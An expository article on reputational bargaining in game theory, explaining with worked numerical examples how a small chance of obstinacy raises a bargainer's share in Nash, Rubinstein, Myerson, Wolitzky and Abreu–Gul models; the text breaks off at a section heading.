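# Reputational Bargaining with Obstinate Types and the Payoff to Apparent Stubbornness

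## Dividing a surplus, and why stubbornness might pay

Reputational bargaining is part of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. It concerns two parties who must agree on how to divide something of value, when each suspects that the other may be too stubborn ever to accept less than a fixed share. Even a slight suspicion gives ordinary negotiators, who would settle for less if pressed, a reason to act stubborn, and much of the theory works out how much the pretence gains them. Economists usually have strikes, lawsuits and wars in mind.

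The question also arises for artificial intelligence, because some proposals would set an AI's objectives by negotiating or computing a bargain among different people's values. If being stubborn gets someone a larger share, people might have a reason to make their values less compromising before the bargaining starts.

Suppose Ana and Ben can share one unit of money once they agree how to divide it. This unit is the *surplus*, the value that exists only if they agree. Each has a *demand*, written α (alpha), which is the share he or she insists on. If Ana demands 0.7 and Ben demands 0.6, the demands total more than one, so neither gets anything until one of them makes a *concession*, accepting the other's demand and taking what is left. Ana would get 0.4 by conceding, and Ben would get 0.3. The *fallback outcome* is what each gets if they never agree, which for now is zero for both.

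The bargainers lose value while they argue. Each has a *discount rate* r, the rate at which a payoff loses value with delay, so a share x agreed at time t is worth x·e^(−rt) today. Half the unit a year from now is worth 0.476 today at a rate of 5% a year, and 0.452 at 10%. A lower rate means more patience.

Both therefore want an early deal, and either would take almost any deal over none. This willingness makes it hard to settle on a division. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "there is no resting place," because whatever division they consider, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it.

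### Two benchmarks

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a resting place by asking what conditions a reasonable settlement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both. If the situation is symmetric, the two should gain equally. And if some deals that they would not have chosen anyway become unavailable, their choice should stay the same. Nash measured each person's gains in utility, a numerical scale of preference whose unit is arbitrary, and proved that only one rule fits: choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains over the fallback outcome,

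(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u is what a person gets from the deal and d is what that person gets without it. For Ana and Ben, if money is all that counts and its value to each is proportional to the amount, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest at one half. Give Ana a fallback of 0.2 and the product becomes (x − 0.2)(1 − x), largest at 0.6. She keeps the 0.2 she could have had anyway and gets half of the remaining 0.8.

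The rule uses a product rather than a sum because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten could change which deal has the largest sum, but not which has the largest product. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a ball that Bill values at 2 and Jack at only 1. The gains are then 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a product of only 56.

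Nash assumes that the bargainers have equal skill, and time plays no part in his model. Ariel Rubinstein added time in 1982 with a model of haggling. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) compares it to the practice of street markets and bazaars. Ana proposes a division. Ben either accepts or refuses and makes his own proposal after a fixed interval, and they can continue alternating without limit. Neither believes a threat that the other would have no interest in carrying out.

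Write δ₁ and δ₂ for what one unit, received one interval from now, is worth today to Ana and to Ben. Let x be Ana's share when she proposes and y be Ben's share when he proposes. Ben will accept anything at least as good as waiting for his own turn, which is worth δ₂y to him, and Ana has no reason to offer more. So 1 − x = δ₂y. The same reasoning with the roles swapped gives 1 − y = δ₁x, and together the two equations yield

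x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose Ana's discount rate is 5% a year and Ben's is 10%, with a year between offers. Ana gets 68.3% of the unit if she makes the first offer and 65.0% if Ben does. The advantage of going first fades as the interval between offers shrinks. In the limit of very frequent offers, each player i gets r_j/(r_i + r_j), where r is the discount rate and j is the other player, so Ana gets 0.10/0.15, or two thirds. Ben's impatience reduces his share even though nobody waits. They agree on the first offer because both can foresee what waiting would bring.

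With equal rates, the formula gives one half, as Nash's rule does. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) explained this match in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* by proving that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. When the rates differ, Rubinstein's division maximizes a weighted product, with Ana's gain raised to the power r₂ and Ben's to the power r₁.

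The predicted split depends on the exact rules of the game. Pei (2023), in the lecture *Reputational Bargaining I*, considers what happens if one side makes two offers for every one from the other. By the same reasoning as before, if the two people are equally patient, the one who makes more offers gets two thirds of the surplus instead of half. The form of the waiting cost matters too. Binmore and colleagues report that if each round of delay costs a fixed sum rather than a percentage, the bargainer with the smaller cost takes all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference. Real negotiations seldom have a rule about whose turn it is, so an outside observer often couldn't tell which version applies.

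### Binding oneself

Schelling looked for the answer in tactics instead. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that in graduate school he read reviews of the founding book of game theory, but not the book itself, and got the idea that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. He then spent five years working on the Marshall Plan and in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing this happen.

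Schelling's central example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if the price is any higher than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001, more than the house is worth, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling suggested that union officials do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks, so that the officials would lose their posts if they accepted less than the union demands.

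The tactic has obvious weaknesses. The seller may find the third party and pay a modest sum to cancel the bet. Both sides may also commit at once. If two people each post a letter with an irrevocable final offer before the other's arrives, there is no sale, though both wanted one. Still, the example recasts bargaining as a "struggle to establish commitments" to favorable positions, rather than a search for a fair or natural division. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes the phrase from Schelling's later work.

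Most people have no such bet available. They can only announce that they will not budge, and a buyer who would pay $19,000 can say this as easily as one who would not, so the seller learns nothing from it. Binmore and colleagues remark that an opponent can dismiss such threats as "mere bombast" unless carrying them out would benefit whoever made them. Assuming that announcements are binding would not help the theorist either. If Ana could commit herself to any share α, Ben's best reply would be to accept 1 − α, and every division would again be possible.

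Yet some announcements do work. Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A calculating negotiator would struggle to look that obstinate, but the person behind the door cannot be sure whether the man is calculating or obstinate. Schelling left the observation informal, and a model of that doubt came a generation later.

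### The obstinate type

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), describes two ways to model commitment. The theorist can add explicit moves by which players bind themselves at a cost, as Schelling's buyer does with the bet. Reputational bargaining instead keeps the original game of offers and replies and adds uncertainty about who is playing.

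The basic ingredient of reputational bargaining models is the *obstinate type*. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) defines it by a single number α between 0 and 1. This bargainer always demands a share α of the surplus, accepts any offer of at least α, and rejects anything less. Other papers call it a commitment, behavioral or irrational type. Everyone else is a *flexible bargainer*, who maximizes expected payoff and concedes when that is best. The obstinate type's complete rigidity is a simplification that keeps the mathematics tractable. Abreu and Gul have in mind people who follow a rule of thumb or a local bargaining convention, as well as people who are simply stubborn.

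Ana knows whether she is obstinate, but Ben does not. Her *reputation*, written z, is the probability he currently assigns to her being obstinate. The word does not imply esteem. This usage follows *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), in which a player's reputation is what others believe about that player's unknown characteristics and use to make predictions.

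Milgrom and Roberts were working on a puzzle of Reinhard Selten's about a chain store, not on bargaining. The store faces a possible competitor in each of its towns, one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market, but a few early price wars ought to frighten off later entrants. Selten showed that the store nevertheless never fights, and every competitor enters. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the store will share. A price war in the second-to-last town therefore cannot affect the last, so the store will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

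A small doubt is enough to stop this unravelling. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) let the entrants suspect that the store might enjoy fighting. In their worked example, entrants who put the chance at one in a thousand stay out while more than ten towns remain, because even a store that dislikes price wars would fight one to maintain that suspicion. Milgrom and Roberts supposed instead that the store might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting, whatever the cost. They found that as the entrants' doubt shrinks toward zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the store can still deter entry. The obstinate type in bargaining closely resembles this rule-following store. Roger Myerson introduced it to bargaining in 1991, in a game where only one side might be obstinate.

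What makes a small doubt grow is arithmetic. Say Ben starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that Ana is obstinate. He also expects that a flexible Ana would give way within the first week with probability 90%. The week passes and she has not conceded. An obstinate Ana would certainly have held out this long; a flexible one had a 10% chance of doing so. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new reputation:

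z = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.092.

One refusal has multiplied Ana's reputation ninefold. If Ben expects the same of a flexible Ana in each of the next two weeks and she still holds out, her reputation climbs to 50% and then to 91%. In general, if a flexible bargainer would have conceded by now with probability c, holding out raises a reputation from z to z / (z + (1 − z)(1 − c)). Fanning and Wolitzky write this as z/(1 − F), where F = (1 − z)c is the probability of a concession by that time, allowing for the chance that the bargainer is obstinate.

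Abreu and Gul base much of their case for the approach on this effect. The theory matters even when the initial chance of irrationality is only 1%, because that chance grows during a deadlock. After a few weeks, Ben has to decide how to deal with somebody who, on the evidence, is quite probably immovable.

The calculation depends heavily on c, which in turn depends on what flexible people choose to do, and they too can see the advantage of holding out. If every flexible Ana sat out the first week, c would be zero and Ben would learn nothing from her silence. In Kreps and Wilson's game, the balance can be calculated exactly. Suppose entrants would gain as much from an unopposed entry as they would lose in a price war, and a store has three towns left and a reputation of one in ten. If a competitor enters, a store that dislikes fighting still fights with probability one third, so a price war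 raises its reputation to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓), or one in four. If ordinary stores never bluffed, a single price war would raise that reputation to certainty, and bluffing would then pay.

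## When only one side might be obstinate

Myerson modified Rubinstein's game of alternating offers so that one player might, with some small probability, be an obstinate type with demand α, while everyone knows that the other player is flexible. In the textbook *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict* (1991), Myerson proved that if offers are frequent enough, the player who might be obstinate cannot end up with much less than α, however small the probability is and whichever player is more patient. Fanning and Wolitzky note that David Kreps had already conjectured the same result and expected it to hold whatever the rules about who makes offers and when.

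Suppose Ana and Ben both have a discount rate of 10% a year. If Ben knows that Ana is flexible, each of them gets half in Rubinstein's game. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that Ana is an obstinate type who demands 0.8. With frequent offers, she gets very nearly 0.8 almost at once, whether she is obstinate or flexible, and Ben gets about 0.2. Ben concedes even though he is 99% sure that she is bluffing.

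Ana's impatience doesn't help Ben much. If her discount rate were ten times his, Rubinstein's formula would give her one eleventh of the unit, about 0.09, but with a 1% chance that she is obstinate, she would still get close to 0.8.

### Ben cannot hold out forever

The proof first shows that if Ana never budges, Ben must give in by some definite date. Whenever her demand stands, he can accept it and get 0.2. He will refuse only if he expects her to do something fairly soon that an obstinate type would not do.

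At 10% a year, money that arrives 23 years from now is worth a tenth of its face value. Suppose Ben plans to refuse for at least that long, and let p be the probability that Ana softens in the meantime. If she does, he gets at most the whole unit. If she doesn't, anything he gets afterwards is worth at most 0.1 today. Refusing makes sense only if

p + 0.1(1 − p) ≥ 0.2,

so p must be at least one ninth. If 23 years pass and Ana has not softened, Bayes' rule multiplies her reputation by at least 9/8. Forty such stretches would take a reputation of 1% past 100%, which is impossible, so Ben must give in before the fortieth is over.

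That allows Ben about nine centuries, which is too long to be a useful forecast, but the proof only requires that the date exist. T denotes this date, the latest time at which Ben could still be refusing Ana if she has never budged.

### Why the date moves to the start

Ana can also work out T. Ten days before T, a flexible Ana knows that she will have 0.8 within ten days if she keeps insisting. That is worth 0.7978 to her now, and she won't settle for less. So even if she compromises, Ben can get at most 0.2022. He is now gambling on an extra 0.0022 rather than on the whole unit, as he was earlier.

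Suppose he holds out until one day before T. By then he can get at most 0.2002. Discounted back nine days, that is worth 0.1997, slightly less than the 0.2 he could have taken immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only if Ana is likely enough to soften during those nine days, and the necessary probability is again at least one ninth.

With one day left, the same calculation applies to the next nine-tenths of a day. Ben's cost of waiting and his largest possible gain have both shrunk tenfold, so the necessary probability is unchanged. The same is true for nine-tenths of the time remaining after that, and so on. Each stretch multiplies Ana's reputation by at least 9/8, so after forty stretches there would be no probability left that she is flexible.

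But any T later than zero leaves room for more than forty stretches if offers come often enough for Ben to have a chance to accept during each one. So as the interval between offers shrinks to zero, T must shrink to zero too, which means Ben gives in at the start.

The same reasoning explains why the result doesn't depend on the initial probability or the players' patience. If the chance that Ana is obstinate were one in a million, reaching the contradiction would take 118 stretches instead of forty. If she were ten times as impatient as Ben, she would settle for less as T approached, so he would have more to gain by waiting, and a smaller probability of softening would keep him going. Cutting the time more steeply, so that each stretch is a hundredth as long as the one before, would still produce a contradiction after about 315 stretches. Abreu and Gul adapt Myerson's proof and do this count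 for any demand and any pair of discount rates.

The theorem describes the limit as offers become more and more frequent, so it doesn't establish how frequent they must be in an actual negotiation. A crude count uses forty stretches of time, each a tenth as long as the one before, which reduces a year to an interval too short for anyone to make an offer. With a finer count, offers would not need to be as frequent.

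The result also depends on the obstinate type being exactly as rigid as the definition requires. Abreu and Gul give an example that a referee suggested. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the type demands 0.6 but would accept 0.48. If Ben offers 0.48, the supposedly obstinate Ana accepts. A flexible Ana refuses, which reveals that she is flexible, and she gets the even split of Rubinstein's game, 0.5 rather than 0.6.

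Wolitzky's lecture notes point to another gap in the argument. Some people may insist on 0.8 for a long time and then accept anything. Such a person isn't calculating what she could get by lasting until T, so Ben might get far more than 0.2022 by outwaiting her. The step that shrinks T to zero therefore fails.

### The Coase conjecture

Fanning and Wolitzky call Myerson's result a "reputational Coase conjecture", after an argument about monopoly that Ronald Coase published in 1972. Coase considered the US government as the only seller of federal land. If it set a high monopoly price, it would want to cut the price for everyone else once the keenest buyers had bought. Other buyers would expect the cut and refuse to pay the high price, so the government would in effect be competing with itself at later dates. Coase concluded that a seller who cannot promise to keep the price high may have to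 charge a competitive price from the start.

The bargaining version has one seller and one buyer, and only the buyer knows what the good is worth to him. Wolitzky's notes work through an example from Sobel and Takahashi (1983) in which the good is worth nothing to the seller and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who could commit to a single price would ask for 0.5, but one who can make a new offer every round opens lower. If a unit of money one round later is worth 0.9 today, the opening price in their equilibrium is 0.24. It falls to 0.09 if that unit is worth 0.99, and to 0.01 if it is worth 0.9999. When offers are very frequent, every buyer pays about what the buyer who values the good least would pay.

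Myerson replaced the least eager buyer with an obstinate type. Ben is in the seller's position. He would like to hold out for a better deal from a flexible Ana, but he can't commit to refusing once it no longer benefits him. In both cases, the uninformed side treats everybody as the toughest opponent it might be facing, even if that opponent is rare. Fanning and Kloosterman later tested the underlying prediction in the laboratory.

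The two opponents are tough for different reasons, though. A buyer who values the good at 0.1 refuses to pay 0.2 because they would lose money, while an obstinate Ana turns down 0.6 even though she would gain from accepting it.

### What Ana can guarantee if Ben's beliefs are wrong

Myerson's proof assumes that the players are in equilibrium, meaning that each has correct beliefs about the other's plan and chooses the best reply to it. Two strangers who bargain once have little opportunity to acquire such beliefs.

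Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asked how much of the result remains without them. Ana announces a path of demands, which may change over time, and with probability z she becomes committed to it. Ben knows this, and he chooses whatever is best for him given his beliefs. But those beliefs can be anything at all, as long as he assigns a probability of at least z to Ana sticking to her announcement. The largest share that she can be sure of, whatever Ben believes, is

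1 / (1 − ln z),

where ln is the natural logarithm. To secure it she has to raise her demand over time. Wolitzky also calculated what she could guarantee if she had to keep her demand fixed, as Myerson's obstinate type does.

| Probability that Ana is committed (z) | Guaranteed share, rising demand | Guaranteed share, best fixed demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.05 |

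These shares are far below 0.8, but they are large compared with z and fall slowly as z shrinks. When z is one in a million, Ana can still guarantee herself 0.07 with a rising demand.

The formula comes from finding which of Ben's possible beliefs is worst for Ana. Ben will wait only if he expects an uncommitted Ana to give in. The worst belief is that she will hand over the entire surplus, at a rate that makes him just willing to wait. If he expected her to surrender more slowly, he would accept her demand now, while if he expected it sooner, each day without a surrender would raise her reputation faster and convince him earlier that she is obstinate.

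Suppose Ana opens with a demand of u and raises it at the discount rate r, so at time t she demands α(t) = u·e^(rt). While he waits, Ben loses r(1 − α) in interest on the share she now offers him and rα from the growth in her demand, for a total of r. If Ana surrenders, he gains α. He is just willing to wait if he expects her to surrender at the rate r/α(t), since his expected gain then equals his loss.

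Ben becomes certain that Ana is committed once those rates, summed over time, reach −ln z, which is 4.6 when z is 1%. By the time her demand grows to the whole unit, they sum to (1 − u)/u. The two are equal when u = 1/(1 − ln z). If Ana opens any lower, Ben becomes certain while there is still something left for him, and he accepts because the offer will only get worse. If she opens higher, her demand may reach the whole unit before he is certain. He then gains nothing by accepting, and the deadlock may be permanent.

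If z is 1% and the discount rate is 10%, Ana would open at just under 0.18, ask for 0.29 after five years, and ask for everything after about seventeen. The deal is worth the same to her in today's money whenever Ben accepts. With a fixed demand, each year he holds out reduces her payoff, which is why the figures in the last column of the table are so much lower. When z is very small, the rising demand guarantees her about 2.7 times as much as a fixed one.

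She shouldn't raise her demand faster than the discount rate, either. A larger demand leaves Ben less to lose by refusing, so a smaller chance that she'll give in is enough to keep him waiting, and her reputation grows more slowly. Wolitzky thinks a real bargainer could reasonably make a rising demand. In most US states, defendants in injury cases must pay interest on damages for the period before judgment, and unions sometimes demand pay for the days they spent on strike.

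### Why 0.8 can be worth almost nothing

If Ana has a fixed demand of 0.8 and a 1% chance of being committed, Myerson's theorem gives her about 0.8 at once. With the same numbers, under the worst belief that Wolitzky allows, Ben expects an uncommitted Ana to surrender everything at a rate of 2.5% a year. That rate is enough to keep him refusing, and it raises her reputation so slowly that he could hold out for 184 years. A deal reached then would be worth less than a hundred-millionth of the unit to her today.

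The two cases differ in how much Ben thinks he could gain by waiting. In equilibrium he knows that a flexible Ana expects to get 0.8 shortly, so he can't hope to get much more than 0.2 from her. With so little to gain, he will wait only if she is very likely to give in soon, and when she doesn't, her reputation for obstinacy rises sharply. If his beliefs may be wrong, he can imagine that she is about to give him everything. Even a small chance of that is worth waiting for, and her continued refusal is only weak evidence against it.

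Ben can make this mistake even if he is rational. Wolitzky shows that Ana can't guarantee herself any more even if each player knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on, because a player with this knowledge can still guess wrong about the other's plan.

The guarantee is a minimum, and Ana may do much better. Whatever path of demands she announces, every payoff from the guaranteed amount up to almost the whole unit is compatible with some belief she could reasonably hold about Ben. Myerson's 0.8 lies within that range and is the better guide when Ben has a good idea of the way flexible people in Ana's position behave. In a single negotiation between strangers, it may be far too high.

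Patience also matters again without equilibrium beliefs. As Ana becomes vastly more patient than Ben, her guarantee approaches the whole unit, but at comparable discount rates it stays modest. A 1% chance that Ben is committed too hardly changes her guarantee, lowering it from 0.178 to 0.177. Myerson's conclusion is much less robust to this possibility, because each player then has a reason to wait for the other to give in.

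## When both sides might be obstinate: the war of attrition

Abreu and Gul allow Ben, as well as Ana, to be obstinate. Ana is obstinate with probability z_A and Ben with probability z_B, and their obstinate types demand α_A and α_B. Both know these four numbers, but each knows only his or her own type. The two demands add up to more than one, so two obstinate types would never agree.

In the basic model, Ana and Ben state their demands, and at every moment afterwards each of them either holds out or concedes. If Ana concedes first, she gets 1 − α_B and Ben gets α_B. If Ben concedes first, she gets α_A and he gets 1 − α_A. An obstinate type never concedes. A flexible bargainer makes the same demand as the obstinate type and decides only how long to wait for the other to concede. Neither side can propose a compromise, but Abreu and Gul proved that compromise offers would make no difference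 if both sides could make them often enough.

Game theorists call this kind of contest a *war of attrition*. Each side loses something by waiting and hopes that the other will concede first. In the original version, which Wolitzky's lecture notes trace to the biologist John Maynard Smith in 1974, two rivals fight over a prize worth v, and each loses 1 per unit of time while they fight. In the symmetric equilibrium, each rival gives up at a rate of 1/v, so the other's expected gain from fighting a moment longer equals the loss from doing so. The same logic applies to bargaining, though the prize and the loss from waiting are different.

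### How fast each side gives in

Suppose Ana and Ben each demand 0.6 and have a discount rate of 10% a year. If Ana concedes today, she gets 0.4. If Ben concedes instead, she gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. This 0.2 is the part of the surplus that both of them claim. By waiting, Ana loses the interest on 0.4, which is 0.04 a year, or about 0.0033 a month. A 1.7% chance of gaining 0.2 is worth about the same, so if Ben has a 1.7% chance of conceding during the next month, Ana is indifferent between conceding now and conceding a month from now. This monthly chance corresponds to a concession rate of 0.2 a year.

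The general formula follows in the same way. Call one bargainer i and the other j, and let λ_j be the rate at which j concedes, meaning the chance per unit of time that j gives in if neither has done so yet. Bargainer i is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the interest lost equals the expected gain:

r_i(1 − α_j) = λ_j(α_i + α_j − 1),

and therefore

λ_j = r_i(1 − α_j) / (α_i + α_j − 1).

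Kodritsch (2012), in the lecture slides *Abreu and Gul*, derives the same rate by comparing conceding now with conceding a short time later and letting the delay shrink to zero.

Ben's concession rate depends on Ana's discount rate and not on his own. In equilibrium, Ben is indifferent between conceding and waiting, so his own interests don't determine when he should give in. His concession rate is instead the one that makes Ana indifferent between conceding at once and holding out. If Ana became twice as impatient, Ben would have to concede twice as fast to keep her willing to wait.

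The rate is also an average over the two kinds of Ben that Ana might be facing. Since the obstinate kind never concedes, the flexible kind has to concede faster than the average. When Ben's reputation is 1%, a flexible Ben concedes at a rate of 0.202 a year, barely above the average. At 50% the rate is 0.4, and at 90% it is 2, so a flexible Ben who has bluffed that long will probably concede within a few months.

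### Why the contest must take this form

The calculation so far has assumed that both sides are always indifferent. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds in every equilibrium after the first instant.

After the start, neither side can have a moment at which it concedes with positive probability. Suppose there were a 5% chance that Ben would give in at noon on the first of June. That chance would be worth 0.01 to Ana, as much as she loses in interest over three months, so she wouldn't concede in April or May. She would rather wait to see what Ben does. But if Ben knows that Ana won't concede in those months, he has no reason to wait through them and would do better to concede in March. The same argument rules out any other date after the start, and it applies equally to Ana.

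There can be no lull in concessions either. If Ana were certain to hold out throughout July, Ben would never plan to concede in the middle of the month, since he could get the same 0.4 sooner by conceding on the first. Both would then hold out all month. But whoever planned to concede early in August would gain by conceding a few weeks earlier, so they would not both hold out through July.

Each bargainer's possible concession dates must therefore be spread continuously over time. A bargainer will spread concession over many dates only if all of them are equally good, so both bargainers must be indifferent throughout, and the formula for λ_j applies. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the concession rates are constant.

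The first instant is an exception, because Ben can't move a concession at time zero any earlier. Either he or Ana may therefore concede then with positive probability, but not both. If both might, each would prefer to wait a moment and see whether the other had conceded.

The contest also has a definite end, because only flexible bargainers concede, and they do so at a constant rate, so eventually anyone still holding out must be obstinate. Both sides' reputations for obstinacy must reach 1 at the same moment. If Ana's reached 1 while Ben might still be flexible, a flexible Ben would see that waiting was hopeless and concede immediately. That would put a positive probability of concession at a single moment. Ana would have anticipated this and stopped conceding a little earlier, so her reputation could not have reached 1 then. Kreps and Wilson had found the same simultaneous finish in a version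 of the chain-store game where both the store and its competitor might be obstinate.

This last property gives the model a single equilibrium. If Ana and Ben were both certain to be flexible, the war of attrition would have many equilibria. Either might give in at once, expecting the other never to, or one of them might concede at the start with any probability in between. Kodritsch explains why a small chance of obstinacy rules out the extreme cases. Suppose a flexible Ana were certain to concede immediately in equilibrium. If she didn't, Ben would conclude that she was obstinate and would concede himself a moment later. A flexible Ana would therefore wait that moment, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

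### The race between reputations

While the contest continues, each side's reputation grows exponentially at its own concession rate. In the example, where both sides demand 0.6, Ben's reputation starts at 1% and reaches 2.7% after five years, 7.4% after ten, 20% after fifteen, 55% after twenty and 100% after 23. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, describe the whole equilibrium path as a possible concession by one side at the start, followed by exponential growth until both reputations reach 100% at the same time.

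If bargainer i doesn't concede at time zero, i's reputation reaches 1 at the time

T_i = −ln z_i / λ_i.

Fanning and Wolitzky suggest thinking of this as a race that the player with the smaller T wins. The two times usually differ, but both reputations have to reach certainty at the same time, so the loser needs a head start. The only way to get one is for a flexible loser to sometimes give in at the very beginning, which makes a loser who doesn't give in look more obstinate from then on.

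The size of the head start follows from Bayes' rule. Let F_j(0) be the probability that j concedes at time zero, allowing for the chance that j is obstinate and won't. If j is still there a moment later, j's reputation has jumped from z_j to z_j/(1 − F_j(0)). It then grows at the rate λ_j and has to reach 1 at T_i, the winner's time:

z_j · e^(λ_j T_i) / (1 − F_j(0)) = 1.

Substituting for T_i gives

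F_j(0) = 1 − z_j · z_i^(−λ_j/λ_i).

The payoffs are now easy to read off. Conceding at the start is one of the loser's best choices, so a flexible loser j expects exactly what an immediate concession would bring, 1 − α_i. The winner i gets α_i if j concedes at once. If j doesn't, the winner is indifferent between conceding and waiting from then on, which is worth 1 − α_j. A flexible winner therefore expects

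F_j(0)·α_i + (1 − F_j(0))(1 − α_j).

A truly obstinate bargainer gets less than a flexible one because it never accepts the smaller share, even when waiting has become pointless.

### Three disputes

The table shows the results for three disputes in which both sides discount the future at 10% a year. The expected shares are for flexible bargainers and are discounted to the present.

| | Evenly matched | Ana looks more stubborn | Ana is greedier |
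|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's demand and reputation | 0.6, 1% | 0.6, 2% | 0.6, 1% |
| Ben's demand and reputation | 0.6, 1% | 0.6, 1% | 0.5, 1% |
| Ana's concession rate per year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ben's concession rate per year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ana's time in the race (T_A) | 23.0 years | 19.6 years | 11.5 years |
| Ben's time in the race (T_B) | 23.0 years | 23.0 years | 9.2 years |
| Concession at time zero | none | Ben, 50% | Ana, 60% |
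| Ana's expected share | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben's expected share | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Lost to delay | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

When the two are evenly matched, the race is a tie and neither concedes at the start. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.2 a year, so they reach agreement at a combined rate of 0.4 a year. Half of all such disputes end within 21 months, but some drag on for a decade or more. Whoever holds out longer gets 0.6 and whoever gives in gets 0.4, but delay reduces each flexible bargainer's average payoff to 0.4, the same as conceding on the first day. Two bargainers known to be flexible would split the surplus evenly and get 0.5 each.

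Almost all of this loss comes from flexible people waiting for each other. Very little comes from permanent deadlock, which happens only if both are obstinate, a chance of one in ten thousand. The loss equals the amount in dispute, which is 2α − 1 when both demand α. If both demanded 0.8, each would expect 0.2 and 60% of the surplus would be lost. More patience doesn't help, because if both discount rates were halved, both sides would concede half as fast, and the longer wait would cancel the benefit of the lower rates. Making obstinate people rarer doesn't help either. If each side had a one in a million chance of being obstinate, the contest could last 69 years instead of 23, and a flexible bargainer would still expect 0.4.

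That result depends on people thinking Ana and Ben equally likely to be obstinate. In the second dispute, they put the probability at 2% for Ana and 1% for Ben, and everything else is the same. Ben is now behind in the race, so he has to concede at once with probability one half. If he doesn't, his reputation doubles to 2%, and the two are evenly matched from then on. The extra percentage point raises Ana's expected share from 0.40 to 0.50.

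Ben still expects 0.40. Her gain comes entirely from agreements that he now reaches with her immediately instead of after a long wait, which reduces the amount lost to delay from 0.20 to 0.10.

With equal demands and equal patience, the probability of an initial concession simplifies to 1 − z_j/z_i, the form that *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) uses for its two-person benchmark. Only the ratio of the two reputations matters, so a reputation of two in a million against Ben's one in a million would help Ana as much as 2% against 1%. If her reputation were 10% against Ben's 1%, he would concede at once with probability 90%, and her expected payoff would be 0.58.

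The same formula connects this game to Myerson's theorem about one-sided obstinacy. If Ana's reputation is 1% and Ben is certainly flexible, she gets 0.6 and he gets 0.4, as Myerson found. If Ben's reputation rises to 0.5%, he concedes at once only half the time, and Ana's expected share drops to 0.5. At 1% it drops to 0.4. Ben's expected share stays at 0.4 throughout. His growing reputation for obstinacy reduces Ana's share by a third without raising his own, because it only makes him willing to fight. He starts to gain only when his reputation passes hers.

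In the third dispute the reputations are equal again, but Ben demands 0.5 while Ana still demands 0.6. They are now fighting over only 0.1, so both concede faster than before. Ana is the one who falls behind. Her demand leaves Ben 0.4, and his demand leaves her 0.5. Ben therefore loses less interest by waiting than she does, and a slower rate of concession on her part is enough to keep him waiting. Because people expect her to concede slowly, her persistence is weaker evidence that she is obstinate, and her reputation grows at 40% a year against his 50%. To catch up, she has to concede at once with probability

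1 − 0.01 × 0.01^(−0.4/0.5) = 1 − 0.01^0.2 ≈ 0.60.

Counting later concessions as well, Ana gives in about 78% of the time.

After the opening moment, Ben concedes faster than Ana, yet he is the stronger of the two. Wolitzky's notes describe a related puzzle in wars of attrition without obstinate types, where the rival who values the prize more gives up faster and so wins less often. Adding obstinate types resolves it. If a rival would give up quickly when flexible, then one who is still fighting much later must be obstinate. That rival's reputation for obstinacy therefore grows fast, and the other side has to make the initial concession.

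Ben's more modest demand makes both of them better off than in the evenly matched dispute. He expects 0.46 instead of 0.40 despite asking for less, because Ana often accepts immediately. She expects 0.50 instead of 0.40, because she gets a larger share when she accepts. This gives bargainers who can choose their demands a reason to moderate them.

Patience matters when both sides might be obstinate, although it didn't when only one might be. If Ben's discount rate in the evenly matched dispute is cut to 5%, Ana's concession rate falls to 0.1, because a more patient Ben needs less encouragement to wait. Her reputation would now take 46 years to reach 1, twice as long as his. She has to concede at once with probability 90%, and Ben's expected share rises to 0.58 while hers stays at 0.40. For both reputations to reach 1 at the same time again, Ana would need to start with a reputation of 10%,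 ten times his. If Ben's initial reputation were one in a million, she would need one in a thousand, which is a thousand times his. The time a reputation takes to reach 1 depends on the logarithm of its initial value, so when obstinate people are rare, a player needs a huge advantage in apparent stubbornness to make up for being modestly less patient.

A small change in one person's patience never affects both expected shares. Abreu and Gul point out that making Ana slightly more impatient either lowers her share or raises Ben's. It lowers hers if she was winning the race, and raises Ben's if she was losing or tied. In both cases the loser's expected share is whatever the winner's demand leaves over. A large change can change who wins the race, and so change both shares. If Ana's discount rate doubled to 20% in the second dispute, she would fall behind, and her share would drop from 0.50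 to 0.40 while Ben's rose from 0.40 to 0.56.

### Why the rules for making offers drop out

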